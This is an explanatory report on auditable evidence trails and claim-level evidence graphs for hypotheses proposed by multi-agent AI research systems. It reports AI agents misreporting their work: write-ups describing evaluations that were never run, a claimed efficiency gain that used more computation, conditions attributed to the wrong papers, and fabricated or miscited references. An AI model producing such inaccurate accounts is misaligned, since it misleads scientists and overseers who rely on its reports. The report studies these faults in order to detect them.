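# Auditable Evidence Trails for Scientific Hypotheses Proposed by AI Agents

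## How groups of AI agents propose hypotheses, and what an evidence trail is

An evidence trail is a record that links a claim to the sources, data, code and decisions behind it. Scientists have long kept partial trails in laboratory notebooks, footnotes and data archives. Evidence trails became more necessary when research groups began to build software in which several language models search the literature, criticise one another's proposals and give a scientist a ranked set of hypotheses. That scientist did none of the reading behind the hypotheses and has no colleague to ask where a particular sentence came from.

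In this report, a claim is one statement that someone can check on its own. A hypothesis is a proposed explanation or prediction that has not yet been established and that a test could count against. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as search or code execution, to pursue a task over many steps. A multi-agent system gives several agents different roles on one task and passes messages or files between them. The scaffold, which some papers call a harness, is the ordinary software around the model. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes it as formatting prompts, routing tool calls, appending each result to the conversation history and repeating until a stopping rule applies. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses "research agent" only for systems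 that select their own next action within at least one stage of the research, which excludes a chatbot that a person prompts step by step.

### One run, from goal to report

In an invented example that this report will return to, a scientist wants an existing drug that might slow disease Y, and a system proposes compound X. The hypothesis that X slows Y rests on three claims: X lowers levels of protein Z, high levels of Z speed up Y in patients, and X reaches the affected tissue. If any of these claims is false, the argument for X fails, though X might still work by another route.

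Co-Scientist, which Google built on its Gemini models, is an example of a group of AI agents that proposes hypotheses. It is unrelated to Coscientist, an earlier chemistry system. Google released a preprint in February 2025, and *Nature* published the full paper on 19 May 2026. *Co-Scientist* (2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the *Nature* paper, describes six specialised agents and a supervisor.

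The run starts with the scientist's goal. The supervisor breaks the goal into steps and coordinates the other agents, several of which can work at once. For disease Y, one step might be to search for what drives the disease, and another to search for drugs that act on those drivers.

A generation agent proposes hypotheses from the literature and from data. Besides web search, the system can query ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, and UniProt, a database of proteins. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method for supplying papers to the model, retrieval-augmented generation. Software queries a source such as Semantic Scholar or Europe PMC, selects the papers or passages closest in meaning to the query, and inserts them into the prompt from which the model generates text. This procedure does not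 link individual sentences in the output to passages in the input. For the evidence trail, either the scaffold must add those links or the model must write citations, which can be wrong.

Next, a proximity agent clusters similar hypotheses, which helps prevent many versions of one idea from crowding out the rest. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty. It might object that the evidence for X comes only from cultured cells. A ranking agent then runs a tournament in which it compares hypotheses in pairs, partly through simulated debates, and gives each an Elo rating, as in chess. An evolution agent refines and combines the top-ranked hypotheses, and the new versions join the tournament. A meta-review agent uses the debates to improve later rounds and writes the final proposal for the scientist.

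According to Google DeepMind, most of the computation goes into verifying hypotheses, including checking claims against literature and data. But all of the agents run on Gemini, so the same kind of model writes and reviews the hypotheses, and it is an open question how much the agents' debates filter out.

Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses but does not perform or analyse experiments, as Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) note in *Kosmos*, so people have to. Laboratory scientists tested some of its drug candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, in vitro (outside a living body). For a good result of this sort, *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes the suitably narrow claim that the system generated candidates that received in vitro support in settings guided by experts. The same restraint would apply to compound X. A fall in Z in a dish of cells would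 support the claim that X lowers Z in those cells, but not the claims about patients or tissue.

Other systems divide the work differently. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system of that name, which has two literature agents, Crow and Falcon, and a data-analysis agent, Finch, while people carry out the experiments in between. Kosmos (Mitchener and colleagues) runs for up to 12 hours in cycles of data analysis and literature search, and its agents share results through a structured store that the developers call a world model. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, which works on machine learning, where experiments are programs, so the system can run its own tests before it writes the paper. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the Co-Scientist and Robin teams both want a scientist involved at all times,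 so someone has to read the systems' output and decide whether to believe it.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, summarise designs of this kind as four stages (plan, execute, synthesise, review) and warn that early mistakes carry through to later stages. If the planner changes the goal from "slow disease Y" to "lower protein Z", the search, tests and write-up may all be done well but address a different question from the one asked.

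### DENDRAL and the inspectable step

The earliest AI systems for science needed a separate evidence trail less. DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Carl Djerassi developed in 1965, inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectra. A mass spectrometer breaks a molecule up and sorts the pieces by mass. DENDRAL generated candidate structures, compared each with the measured spectrum and eliminated those that did not fit. Its knowledge was written as explicit rules, so a chemist who doubted an answer could find the step that eliminated a rival structure and see why.

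Ríos-García and colleagues note that a language-model agent's behaviour derives from statistical regularities the model picks up in training, and that the process leading to its conclusions is largely closed to inspection. Automated research need not be this opaque. Ding and colleagues point to the "Robot Scientist" programme of the 2000s, which automated the full cycle of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation in yeast genomics, and to its successor Adam. Those machines logged their hypotheses in machine-readable form, together with their provenance, the record of where each item came from and what happened to it.

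DENDRAL's openness came with a narrow scope, since its rules covered only one kind of inference from one kind of data. Openness also didn't guarantee that the rules were correct. If one rule had misdescribed how a class of molecules breaks apart, the chemist could have followed every step and still reached the wrong structure.

### The trail, and the records that resemble it

With a language model, the trail has to be built from what the scaffold saves. For the claim that X lowers Z, a usable trail would identify the paper and the passage that reports the fall in Z, along with the cells and dose used. If an agent re-analysed the data, the trail would include the dataset, code and output. It would also record the agent's decisions and the reasons for them, such as why it set aside another paper that reported no effect. An evidence graph stores all this as a network whose nodes are sources,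 reasoning steps and claims, and whose links mark support or contradiction.

One of Robin's proposals shows how an evidence trail can be useful. The system proposed Y-27632, a compound predicted to help retinal cells engulf debris, as a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. When Ghareeb and colleagues later examined the basis for that choice, they found that the literature search had included a single paper in which the compound improved this ability in retinal cells that were poor at it. A reader who knows that the proposal relies on one paper can take that into account and read the paper.

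Auditability is how far an independent reader can check a claim from the record with much less effort than redoing the work. The condition about effort matters because a claim is not usefully auditable if the answer is somewhere in a ten-thousand-page archive. Rasheed and colleagues expect auditability to become the bottleneck, because agents can produce a report in minutes, while a careful reader has to spend time finding which passage supports each sentence.

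Research systems produce several other records that people can mistake for a trail. An activity log lists what ran, such as a query, the forty papers it returned, and a script that finished without an error. The log can show that an agent opened the patient study on protein Z, but not that the claim about patients rests on that study or that the agent read it correctly. Rasheed and colleagues add that a rerun does not establish these things either, because the model may make different choices the next time. Outsiders often lack even the log. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable systems, most of them in computational research, and found that 83% came with released code but only 38% with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

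A model's written reasoning is the text it produces on the way to an answer. A sentence such as "the patient study confirms the role of Z" can appear there whether or not the study influenced the conclusion, even though words like "because" and "therefore" make the text look more like an evidence trail than a log does. Ríos-García and colleagues analysed the traces of agents built on three models from 2024 and 2025, and in 68% of those traces the agent obtained a result and carried on without incorporating it. Newer models may do better, but a record that only mentions a piece of evidence is still weaker than one that shows the evidence affected the conclusion.

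A tool can also give readers a reference list. Google's *Gemini for Science* advertises clickable citations for the claims in Hypothesis Generation, the public tool that Google built with Co-Scientist. A working link saves the reader time, but the link alone doesn't show which passage of the paper bears on the claim, or whether other papers in the same search contradicted it.

### Four faults

The hypothesis about compound X, like any claim, can fail in three separate ways: a reader may be unable to trace it, the cited evidence may not support it, or it may be false.

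Suppose the report cites a 2021 trial of X, with plausible authors and a well-known journal, but no such trial exists. The invented source is a hallucination, the general word for model output that presents something false or made up as fact. A reader discovers it by trying to open the source. The cited claim may happen to be true, but its evidence trail doesn't lead to a real source.

Now suppose the paper is real. It reports that patients with disease Y have more protein Z than healthy people, and the agents' report cites it for the claim that high Z speeds Y. The paper's finding does not entail that claim, meaning that the finding could be true and the claim false, because Z might rise as a result of the disease advancing. A claim that its cited evidence does not back is an unsupported claim, and it stays unsupported on that evidence even if later work proves it right. Rasheed and colleagues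 describe this pattern in ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. Because the syntheses were correct, a chemist who only ran them would not have noticed the wrong attributions.

A gap like this can also appear during writing. For example, "X lowers Z in cultured liver cells" in an early draft may become "X lowers Z" two revisions later. Claim drift is an unresolved mismatch between an accepted claim and the source, code or experiment that the report attributes it to. Changes to code can also cause a mismatch. In one run of The AI Scientist that Rasheed and colleagues describe, the plan was to use cross-validation (repeated tests on portions of the data kept out of training) at several settings. Later revisions of the code effectively tested only one setting, but the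 final write-up still described the broader evaluation.

The claim that X reaches the affected tissue can fail in a less obvious way, when the report states it as fact with no citation, data or code. The claim may come from the model's training, or from a paper that an agent retrieved but the scaffold did not log. Such a claim is unverifiable because the record contains too little to decide whether anything supports it. The reader has found no error but cannot rule one out, and has to search for evidence from scratch.

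The remaining fault, an error in the source itself, can persist even when the trail is perfect. For example, a large study follows patients for five years and concludes that high Z speeds the disease. The report cites the right page, and the passage entails the claim, but this shows only that the claim is true if the passage is. The study is wrong, because older patients have more Z and also decline faster, and its analysis did not adjust for age. A good trail gets a sceptical reader to the study's methods sooner, which may be enough to make them suspect the error, but someone then has to run a better study.

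The same problem arises in data analysis. Robin's second round of experiments identified ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a better candidate than Y-27632. Finch calculated that ripasudil raised the cells' uptake of debris 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold rise. Even a flawless link from the larger number to Finch's code would not help the reader decide which number to believe.

Every statement in a Kosmos report cites either a paper or a notebook of code. Mitchener and colleagues had scientists check 102 statements from three reports without access to the cited papers and code, and the scientists judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. The figure is therefore evidence about whether the statements were true, but it doesn't distinguish inaccurate statements with bad citations from those that followed faithfully from a mistaken source or analysis.

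## How evidence graphs link claims to sources

An evidence trail needs more structure than a list of citations to link each claim to a specific passage and to any paper that counts against the claim. Several proposals for this structure build on a general provenance standard that is older than language-model agents.

### What a complete PROV record leaves open

The World Wide Web Consortium published the W3C PROV standard in 2013. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) explains its three core classes. An entity is a piece of data, such as a PDF or a table. An activity is a process, such as a search or a calculation. An agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, so the term covers people and ordinary scripts as well as language models. Named relations connect the classes: an activity *used* an entity, an entity *wasGeneratedBy* an activity, and an activity *wasAssociatedWith*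 an agent.

Suppose the PROV record of the run behind compound X shows that a search generated a folder of forty papers, and that a writing step used the folder and generated the report. A reader can trace the report back through the writing step, the folder and the search to the original query, with no file or step missing. But a reader who doubts that X lowers protein Z learns only that the writing step used forty papers. The *used* link would be the same whether a paper confirms the claim, refutes it or never mentions X.

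PROV lets a developer register every sentence and passage as an entity and connect them, but the standard relations would still describe where a sentence came from, not what supports it. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, point out that a generated sentence can derive from an earlier draft and have no support in the data it mentions. Laboratories can store the support relation in tags or file names, but then each has its own convention, so two groups that both logged every model call may be unable to run the same query about claims.

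Even a *used* link can overstate the evidence. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) describes a research workbench that distinguishes a file attached to a message from a file that the software observed being opened, and treats neither as proof that a result depended on the file. Records of decisions also need more detail. If a model's output determined that task B came next, the record that B followed A doesn't explain why the system didn't choose C. To explain that choice, the record must at least identify the model version, its input, the rule or threshold applied and the resulting branch, according to Alnasir (2026) in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*.

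PROV-AGENT, the extension by Souza and colleagues, adds nodes to the graph for each prompt, response, model call and tool run, as well as the model's settings, and connects them to the ordinary tasks around them. The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model explores possible control decisions, an analysis routine scores them, and an agent running on GPT-4o picks one. Each choice informs the next, and a print can run to thousands of layers, so one bad answer can spoil many later ones. With the graph, an engineer can start from a faulty layer and trace back to the prompt, scores and sensor data behind an earlier decision.

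This works well when the doubtful item is a decision with a few recorded inputs. A written report is harder because the response may be a single node containing fifty claims, and the prompt a single node containing passages from ten papers. The graph then connects every claim to every paper.

### Claims as nodes

In February 2026 Rasheed and colleagues proposed a graph with separate nodes for the sources an agent retrieved, its reasoning steps and the claims in its answer. For a question q, the graph is G = (V, E), where V is the set of nodes and E is the set of links between them. A source node stores an identifier, a DOI or web address, an excerpt and a timestamp. A reasoning node stores an inference as text, labels it as deduction, induction or synthesis, and names the model that generated it. A claim node stores the statement and its position in the report. Source nodes have no incoming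 links and claim nodes have no outgoing ones, so the graph runs from evidence to conclusions.

Each link in E has the form (u, v, rel, ν). It runs from node u to node v, and its type, rel, is "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite". A "supports" link also has an entailment strength, ν, between 0 and 1, and ν is empty for the other types. In Rasheed and colleagues' illustration, the strengths come from natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one text follows from another, and a citation passes if it scores above 0.5. The strength estimates how far the source, if correct, establishes the claim, not the probability that the claim is true, so a passage from a badly flawed study can still score 0.99.

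To audit a claim, a reader or program starts at the claim's node and follows the links backward, collecting every node that leads to it directly or through other nodes. These nodes form the claim's provenance path. For "X lowers Z", the path might contain one paper and one reasoning step instead of forty papers. It includes nodes regardless of link type, so papers that contradict the claim also appear. Seeing them is useful to a reader, but a program that ignored link types would count them as support.

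The text in a reasoning node, like any written reasoning, may not describe what actually led to the claim. A reader can still check support by comparing the passage with the claim, so an inaccurate account is a bigger problem when the reader wants to know why an agent dismissed a paper.

### Compound X as a graph

In the compound X report, claim 1 (X lowers protein Z) cites source 1, a study in cultured cells. Claim 2 (high Z speeds up disease Y in patients) cites source 2, which followed patients, and source 3, which used only mice. Claim 3 (X reaches the affected tissue) cites no source. The search also returned source 4, a study in which X had no effect on Z, but the report doesn't mention it.

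In the graph, a "supports" link runs from source 1 to claim 1, with a strength of perhaps 0.7, because the source is about cells in a dish and the claim is not limited to them. Source 2 supports claim 2 at 0.9. Source 3 supports claim 2 at only 0.2, because its finding in mice could be correct even if the claim about patients is false. Claim 3 has no incoming links. A "contradicts" link runs from source 4 to claim 1. Source 4 disagrees with source 1, but sources cannot have incoming links, so the graph has to show the disagreement at claim 1.

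The hypothesis that X slows Y rests on all three claims, so it needs a "prerequisite" link from each. This breaks the rule that claims have no outgoing links, so a developer would have to relax the rule or store the three claims as reasoning steps. The link type matters because a program that only counted the links into a node would treat losing one of several sources the same as losing a prerequisite. If source 3 turns out to be worthless, claim 2 still has source 2, but if claim 3 turns out to be false, the argument for the hypothesis fails, however good the evidence for the other two claims.

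A reader with this graph would probably check claim 3 first, because nothing in the graph supports it, and then source 4. The report's reference list shows neither problem. It contains three real papers, and claim 2 looks the best supported because it has two citations, one of them to the mouse study.

Source 4 is in the graph only if some step adds it. A scaffold that builds the graph from the report's citations will never draw the "contradicts" link, because the report doesn't cite Source 4. To find that link, the scaffold has to compare each paper the search returned with each claim in the report. With forty papers and three claims, that means 120 comparisons, most of which will reveal no link.

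### How XCIENTIST builds its graph

XCIENTIST, a system for computational research, starts from a graph of the literature that covers far more than one question. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the graph was built from nearly 50,000 computer science papers indexed by Semantic Scholar.

Wang and colleagues first use a tool called MinerU to convert each full paper into text and merge in structured content such as tables. They parse whole papers because abstracts rarely contain the experimental conditions, detailed comparisons with other methods, or the ways a method fails.

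Extraction into a fixed schema then takes three passes. The first collects the problems a paper addresses, its contributions and innovations, the components of its methods, its limitations and its suggestions for future work. A typical record from this pass contains keywords, a summary, an "insight" about why the item matters, and a verbatim quote from the paper. The second pass finds the datasets and the baselines (existing methods that the paper compares with its own). It is separate because extraction was worse when a single pass covered everything. The third pass matches the names of baselines and datasets against the paper's reference list, corrects variant names and attaches a Semantic Scholar Paper ID to each match.

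Only the quote, of the four fields, should contain the source's own words. A program can search the paper to confirm that the quote appears there, and a reader can compare the quote with the summary to check whether the summary is overstated.

In the last stage, the software assembles the records into a graph with three kinds of node: the methods that papers contribute, the baselines and the datasets. It merges two baseline or dataset nodes if and only if they have the same Paper ID. So when one paper uses a method's full name and another uses an abbreviation, both names lead to the same node, and querying that node returns the comparisons from both papers. Comparison and evaluation links store the metrics, the context and supporting quotes. After merging, the graph has about 385,000 nodes (72,000 methods, 250,000 baselines and 63,000 datasets) and about 1.15 million links.

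XCIENTIST uses separate records, rather than nodes, to link the claims in its own reports to the graph. It records a source and a proposed test for each component of a proposed method, and a "validation contract" lists the implementation, comparisons and outputs that a stage must deliver. The system can therefore still consult the passage that motivated a design when it plans how to test that design. In an audit, Wang and colleagues found that XCIENTIST had lower rates of mismatched or unverifiable claims than three other systems, but they did not measure the graph's contribution separately.

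### What other systems store

Biomedical systems can draw on existing knowledge graphs, in which the nodes are entities such as genes, drugs and diseases, and the links are relations between them. BioDisco, which Ke, George and colleagues introduced in *BIODISCO* (2025), combines PubMed literature searches with queries to one such graph, PrimeKG. In the worked example, about the gene GPR153 and injured blood vessels, the query returns a protein–protein link between CEBPB and GPR153. In a later version of the hypothesis, GPR153 acts through signalling mediated by CEBPB. The link is a reason to consider that idea, but it doesn't show which protein affects the other or in what tissue.

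BioDisco's software also converts the retrieved part of the graph into plain text before passing it to the agent that writes hypotheses. The software outputs each hypothesis as a sentence with scores and supporting evidence, but the graph has no nodes for the hypothesis's separate claims or the passages that support them. For compound X, such a graph might suggest the route from X to Z to Y without helping a reader tell the patient study from the mouse study.

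*Biomedical reasoning in action* (Wysocki, Wysocka and colleagues, 2025) describes M-Reason, a system for cancer research that organises its record by database. One agent reviews evidence on clinical variants from CIViC, another reviews drug–gene evidence from PharmGKB, and a third interprets a statistical analysis of the gene list. Another agent combines their structured reports, with citations, and three reviewing agents must all approve the result. Users can see the logs, prompts and intermediate outputs. The closest equivalent to a graph node is one agent's report on one database, and the design has no typed links between single claims and single pieces of evidence. If CIViC and PharmGKB disagree, the combining agent resolves the disagreement in prose, and the user has to infer from the intermediate reports that there was a conflict.

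M-Reason's largest test involved 82 genes and 81,627 words of evidence, and the system produced its report about 135 times faster than a person could read the evidence. Wysocki and colleagues report that the system kept all the critical findings as the input grew, but they tested only four gene lists.

EviGraph, built for machine-learning research, represents the stages of a study as nodes in a graph, labeled Problem, Gap, Hypothesis, Experiment, Finding and Claim. A problem "identifies" a gap, which "motivates" a hypothesis. An experiment tests the hypothesis and "produces" a finding, which "supports" a claim. During a run, a language model inspects the graph for weak nodes. When it finds one, other agents rewrite that node and everything that depends on it. If the repair increases the number of weak nodes or breaks a previously valid chain, the software rolls back to an earlier version.

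*EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the research gap concerned over-engineered classifiers, but the hypothesis concerned a statistic of the model's attention. The experiment had finished without an error, so a log would have shown no problem. The inspector flagged the mismatch, and the agents regenerated the hypothesis, experiment, finding and claim in that order.

EviGraph has no "contradicts" link and does not include papers as nodes. Each claim needs a chain of links that passes through an experiment in the current run. This suits machine learning, but the claim about patients with disease Y would have no valid chain because its evidence is a published study. EviGraph also leaves out candidate hypotheses that fail an early screening.

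The software writes a paper only when every claim it retains has a valid chain. Ren and colleagues then used a language model to extract claims from the finished papers and count those with traceable support in the run. The share was 37.85%, compared with 27% for the better of two rival systems. Ren and colleagues note that the extraction picks up implicit and broad statements that are hard to ground, which lowers the figure. The writing agent may also have added statements that were never nodes. Even allowing for the strict measure, valid chains in the graph do not guarantee that the text written from it is supported.

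Yin and colleagues' claim-aware observability, proposed in August 2026, is the closest to the graph of Rasheed and colleagues. Every item worth inspecting, such as a draft, a table, a sample or a claim, gets its own record and identifier. A claim's record lists its evidence and can include an "evidence binding", which gives the field the system read, the value it extracted and the comparison it made. A verifier, which may be a script or a person, attaches a verdict such as supported, unsupported, contradicted or in need of human review.

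Suppose a draft reports a 4.2-point gain in accuracy, but the experiment log shows a smaller one. The software extracts the sentence as a claim and binds it to the relevant row of the results table. A numerical checker then records the verdict "unsupported" and both values. A reviewer can retrieve all claims with that verdict without opening the thousands of model calls behind the draft. The proposal does not settle how finely to divide a report into claims, which Yin and colleagues call the hardest question. It also makes bindings optional, and a claim without one may be traceable only to a whole file.

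### Where graphs go wrong

Extraction can put a false statement into a well-formed node. If source 1 reports that X lowered Z "except at the doses used in patients", the extracted summary may be "X lowers Z". Storing a quote helps only if it includes the exception, because a quote cut off before "except" still matches the source text. A reader can find the exception by opening the paper, but a program that works only on the graph can't.

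Experimental conditions also get lost when the graph has no field for them. A source node in the scheme of Rasheed and colleagues has no field for species, dose or tissue, so unless the excerpt mentions that source 3 studied mice, the graph loses that fact. The entailment score for claim 2 may then rise from 0.2 to 0.9, and the graph looks stronger because information is missing. Wang and colleagues count this as claim drift and keep conditions and quotes partly to prevent it.

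XCIENTIST merges methods that share a Paper ID, which avoids joining two methods merely because their names look alike. But some papers introduce more than one method. The rule would merge two baselines from the same paper into one node, and results for the weaker one could then count as evidence about the stronger. BioDisco could match a keyword to the wrong node, because it uses a language model to match a user's keywords to nodes by similarity of meaning. If it matched "protein Z" to a close relative of Z, every link that followed would be accurate but about the wrong protein.

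An evidence graph gives no sign of papers that the search missed. The version of PrimeKG that BioDisco uses dates from April 2022, so later findings can enter only through its literature searches. M-Reason covers three sources and does not yet include PubMed. XCIENTIST can fall back on Semantic Scholar and follow citations from the papers it has, but Wang and colleagues still list dependence on retrieval coverage among its limits. If the search had missed source 4, claim 1 would have one supporting paper and no opposing one, and the graph would look the same as if no contrary study existed.

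### Cost, and whether logs would do

Some developers object that graphs are too expensive to maintain over long runs, and that continuous checking slows agents so much that it defeats the purpose of automation. Rasheed and colleagues reply that unsupported reports waste more resources, both in expert time and in later work that builds on them. They also cite a system that stored its working state as a graph and solved more tasks for less money. This is decent evidence that graphs can be affordable, but that graph helped an agent finish tasks, and adding links for auditors is an extra expense. Their estimate that automated graph checks take milliseconds per claim is plausible for following existing links, but creating those links takes more work, as the 120 comparisons for compound X suggest.

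Yin and colleagues propose a compromise in which most files get only an identifier and a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does), and selected claims get full evidence bindings. For compound X, the obvious claims to select are the three under the hypothesis. The effort saved depends on correctly guessing which claims a reader will doubt.

The other objection is that timestamped logs already provide enough traceability and are much easier to collect. *AIPOCH Open-Science* gives this objection some support. In a controlled test, an ordinary folder with thorough documentation contained evidence for all seven of the study's inspection questions. But the study was about versions, reviews and withheld files, not whether a passage supports a claim.

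Rasheed and colleagues answer the objection with a run in which The AI Scientist claimed to have improved training efficiency, although its method used 23% more computation and took 18% longer. The logs contained the code and the measurements but no record of why higher accuracy had come to count as efficiency, and outside evaluators spent hours reconstructing the run. The example only partly answers the objection, because the logs held enough to refute the claim. A graph might have saved the evaluators those hours, provided that some check had given the link from the measurements to the claim a low score. Yin and colleagues suggest measuring the time saved by timing reviewers with and without claim-level records, and they want the comparison to use the best existing logs rather than deliberately weak ones.

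## Invented references and sources that do not support the claim

An invented source and a real source that does not support its claim both make an evidence trail unreliable, but they have different causes. A language model can invent a reference when it writes one from memory. A mismatch often starts with a search that finds a paper on the right subject whose findings do not support the claim.

### References written from memory

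A language model generates text by repeatedly adding a likely continuation, without consulting a catalogue of papers. If someone asks a model without a search tool for a trial of compound X in disease Y, it can produce the surnames of people who study the disease, a journal that publishes such trials, a recent year and a title in the usual form. Each part is plausible, but nothing ensures that they all belong to one paper. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes these "phantom references" as correctly formatted, suited to their context and nearly impossible to tell from real ones without looking them up.

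On this account, models should cite famous papers most accurately and obscure or recent ones least accurately. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found roughly that pattern. Well-known titles recurred from run to run, while the models were more likely to invent less prominent works. The rate of invention rose from 27.61% for publications dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025. Some of that rise is unavoidable, since a model's training data can't include papers published after it was trained. But it is a problem for hypothesis generation, which depends on recent work.

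The 13 models invented between 14.23% and 94.93% of all their citations. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat rates from such experiments as a likely upper bound for real use, because nobody in the experiments is there to catch the errors. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that newer models can also give more verifiable references if they reason for longer.

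Search helps because an agent can copy a reference from a page it has opened. It doesn't remove the problem. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3–13% of the web addresses these systems cited were fabricated. (A deep research agent searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with citations.)

### Similar wording, opposite findings

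Retrieval software commonly finds relevant papers by converting the query and each stored passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. It then ranks the passages by their cosine similarity to the query. For two embeddings a and b, this is (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

A crude embedding that only counts words shows what can go wrong. Suppose the claim is "compound X lowered protein Z in liver cells", and the library holds two findings:

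- "compound X raised protein Z in liver cells"
- "the drug reduced levels of Z in hepatocytes"

Each sentence has eight distinct words. The first finding shares seven of them with the claim, so its similarity is 7/8, or 0.875. The second shares only "Z" and "in", so it scores 0.25. If "the drug" is compound X, the second finding supports the claim, because hepatocytes are liver cells, but the software ranks it far below the first finding, which contradicts the claim.

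Real embedding models are much better than this. They would place hepatocytes close to liver cells and probably capture some of the difference between "lowered" and "raised". But two sentences that differ only in the verb are still likely to get a high similarity score, and no value of the score means "contradicts". Rasheed and colleagues make the same argument with the claim "Treatment X reduces symptom Y". A search for it returns papers that mention X and Y, whether they show the effect, refute it or study something else. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it can't show which of two statements entails the other. A fall in Z in liver and kidney cells entails a fall in liver cells, but not the reverse, and the score is the same in both directions.

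Rasheed and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is mathematical and that larger models will not remove it. This seems right about the similarity score but too strong about the whole agent. A scientist would want to see the contrary finding, so retrieving it is not a mistake. The mistake occurs when the writing model, which has the text of the passage, cites it for the opposite claim. They also argue that opposing findings average out in the embedding space, but in the usual form of retrieval-augmented generation, the software puts the passages themselves into the prompt without any averaging. Their argument therefore explains why contrary papers reach the writing model, but how often the model then miscites them has to be measured.

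### How often research agents miscite

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed figures, based on 303 questions put to nine public search and research tools. For each answer, a language model split the text into statements, and the software built two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The first grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the second marks which sources a language-model judge found to support it. Citation accuracy is the share of cells marked in the first grid that are also marked in the second.

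In the compound X report, claim 1 cites the cell study, claim 2 cites the patient study and the mouse study, and claim 3 cites nothing. If the judge accepts the cell and patient studies but rejects the mouse study, citation accuracy is 2/3. A separate measure, the share of statements that no listed source supports, is 1/3 because of claim 3.

The results below are from late August 2025. The second column covers only statements relevant to the question.

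| System | Citation accuracy | Statements with no supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues summarise citation accuracy as 40–80%, but GPT-5's ordinary web search falls below that range. Gemini's score is uncertain because it is 50.3% in their table and 40.3% in their text.

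The two columns can differ widely. Perplexity's agent gave about one citation for every five statements. More than half of those citations were accurate, but the sources it listed supported almost none of its relevant statements. A reader who checked only the citations would think the report was much better supported than it was.

These figures depend on the judge, whose verdicts correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (r = 0.62 on 100 checks). They also depend on the questions. More than half were debate questions, some with the answer built in, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Such wording may lead an agent to state the conclusion first and attach sources afterwards. The other 135 questions came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology and are closer to scientific work.

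Measurements from 2026 suggest that the problem has persisted since the 2025 systems. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated 14 models on whether their links worked, whether the linked pages were relevant, and whether the pages supported the statements (factual accuracy). The models consistently gave working links to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three measures for every provider. It also fell as the agents searched more deeply, while the other two held steady. Perhaps deeper searches mostly add pages on the same topic, which gives the model more material to confuse.

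*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* also summarises results from two benchmarks. On DRBench, a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The three sets of numbers are not directly comparable because the tasks and scoring rules differ.

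DRBench's figures also cover only citations whose pages can be opened. If 94% of those citations are accurate but one link in ten is fabricated, only about 85% of all citations are accurate.

Agents that can search seem to cite sources that do not support the claim more often than they invent sources. In *DeepTRACE*, 21–69% of the citations from the systems in the table failed the support test, whereas 3–13% of the addresses in the 2026 test were fabricated. The comparison is rough because the systems and questions differ. None of these tests covered a system built to propose hypotheses, such as Co-Scientist or Robin, so the rates for such systems could be higher or lower.

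### Invented references in published papers

An agent that cites faithfully can still read papers that contain invented references. Zhao and colleagues measured how common these have become by auditing 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

The audit checked whether a work with the cited title exists. The software searched for each title in two large bibliographic databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in spelling, and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that were not academic works, such as news articles, and re-extracted titles that the software had garbled. After a second search, 1.54% remained unmatched, and the team searched Google Scholar for those.

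Many references that fail all these searches are genuine. They may come from obscure journals, or the software may have misread them. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate how many references are invented without labelling any single one as invented. They measure how far the unmatched rate has risen since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and attribute the rise to language models. Their estimate for month t is Nₜ = Rₜ × εₜ, where Rₜ is the number of references and εₜ is the rise in the unmatched rate, adjusted for changes in the venues that authors cite.

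Suppose, for illustration, that 0.2% of references were unmatched before ChatGPT and 0.6% are unmatched now. The excess is 0.4 percentage points, or 4,000 invented references per million. An unmatched reference now has a two-in-three chance of being invented.

By August 2025, the actual excess had reached 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mainly the social sciences. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations across the four collections for all of 2025.

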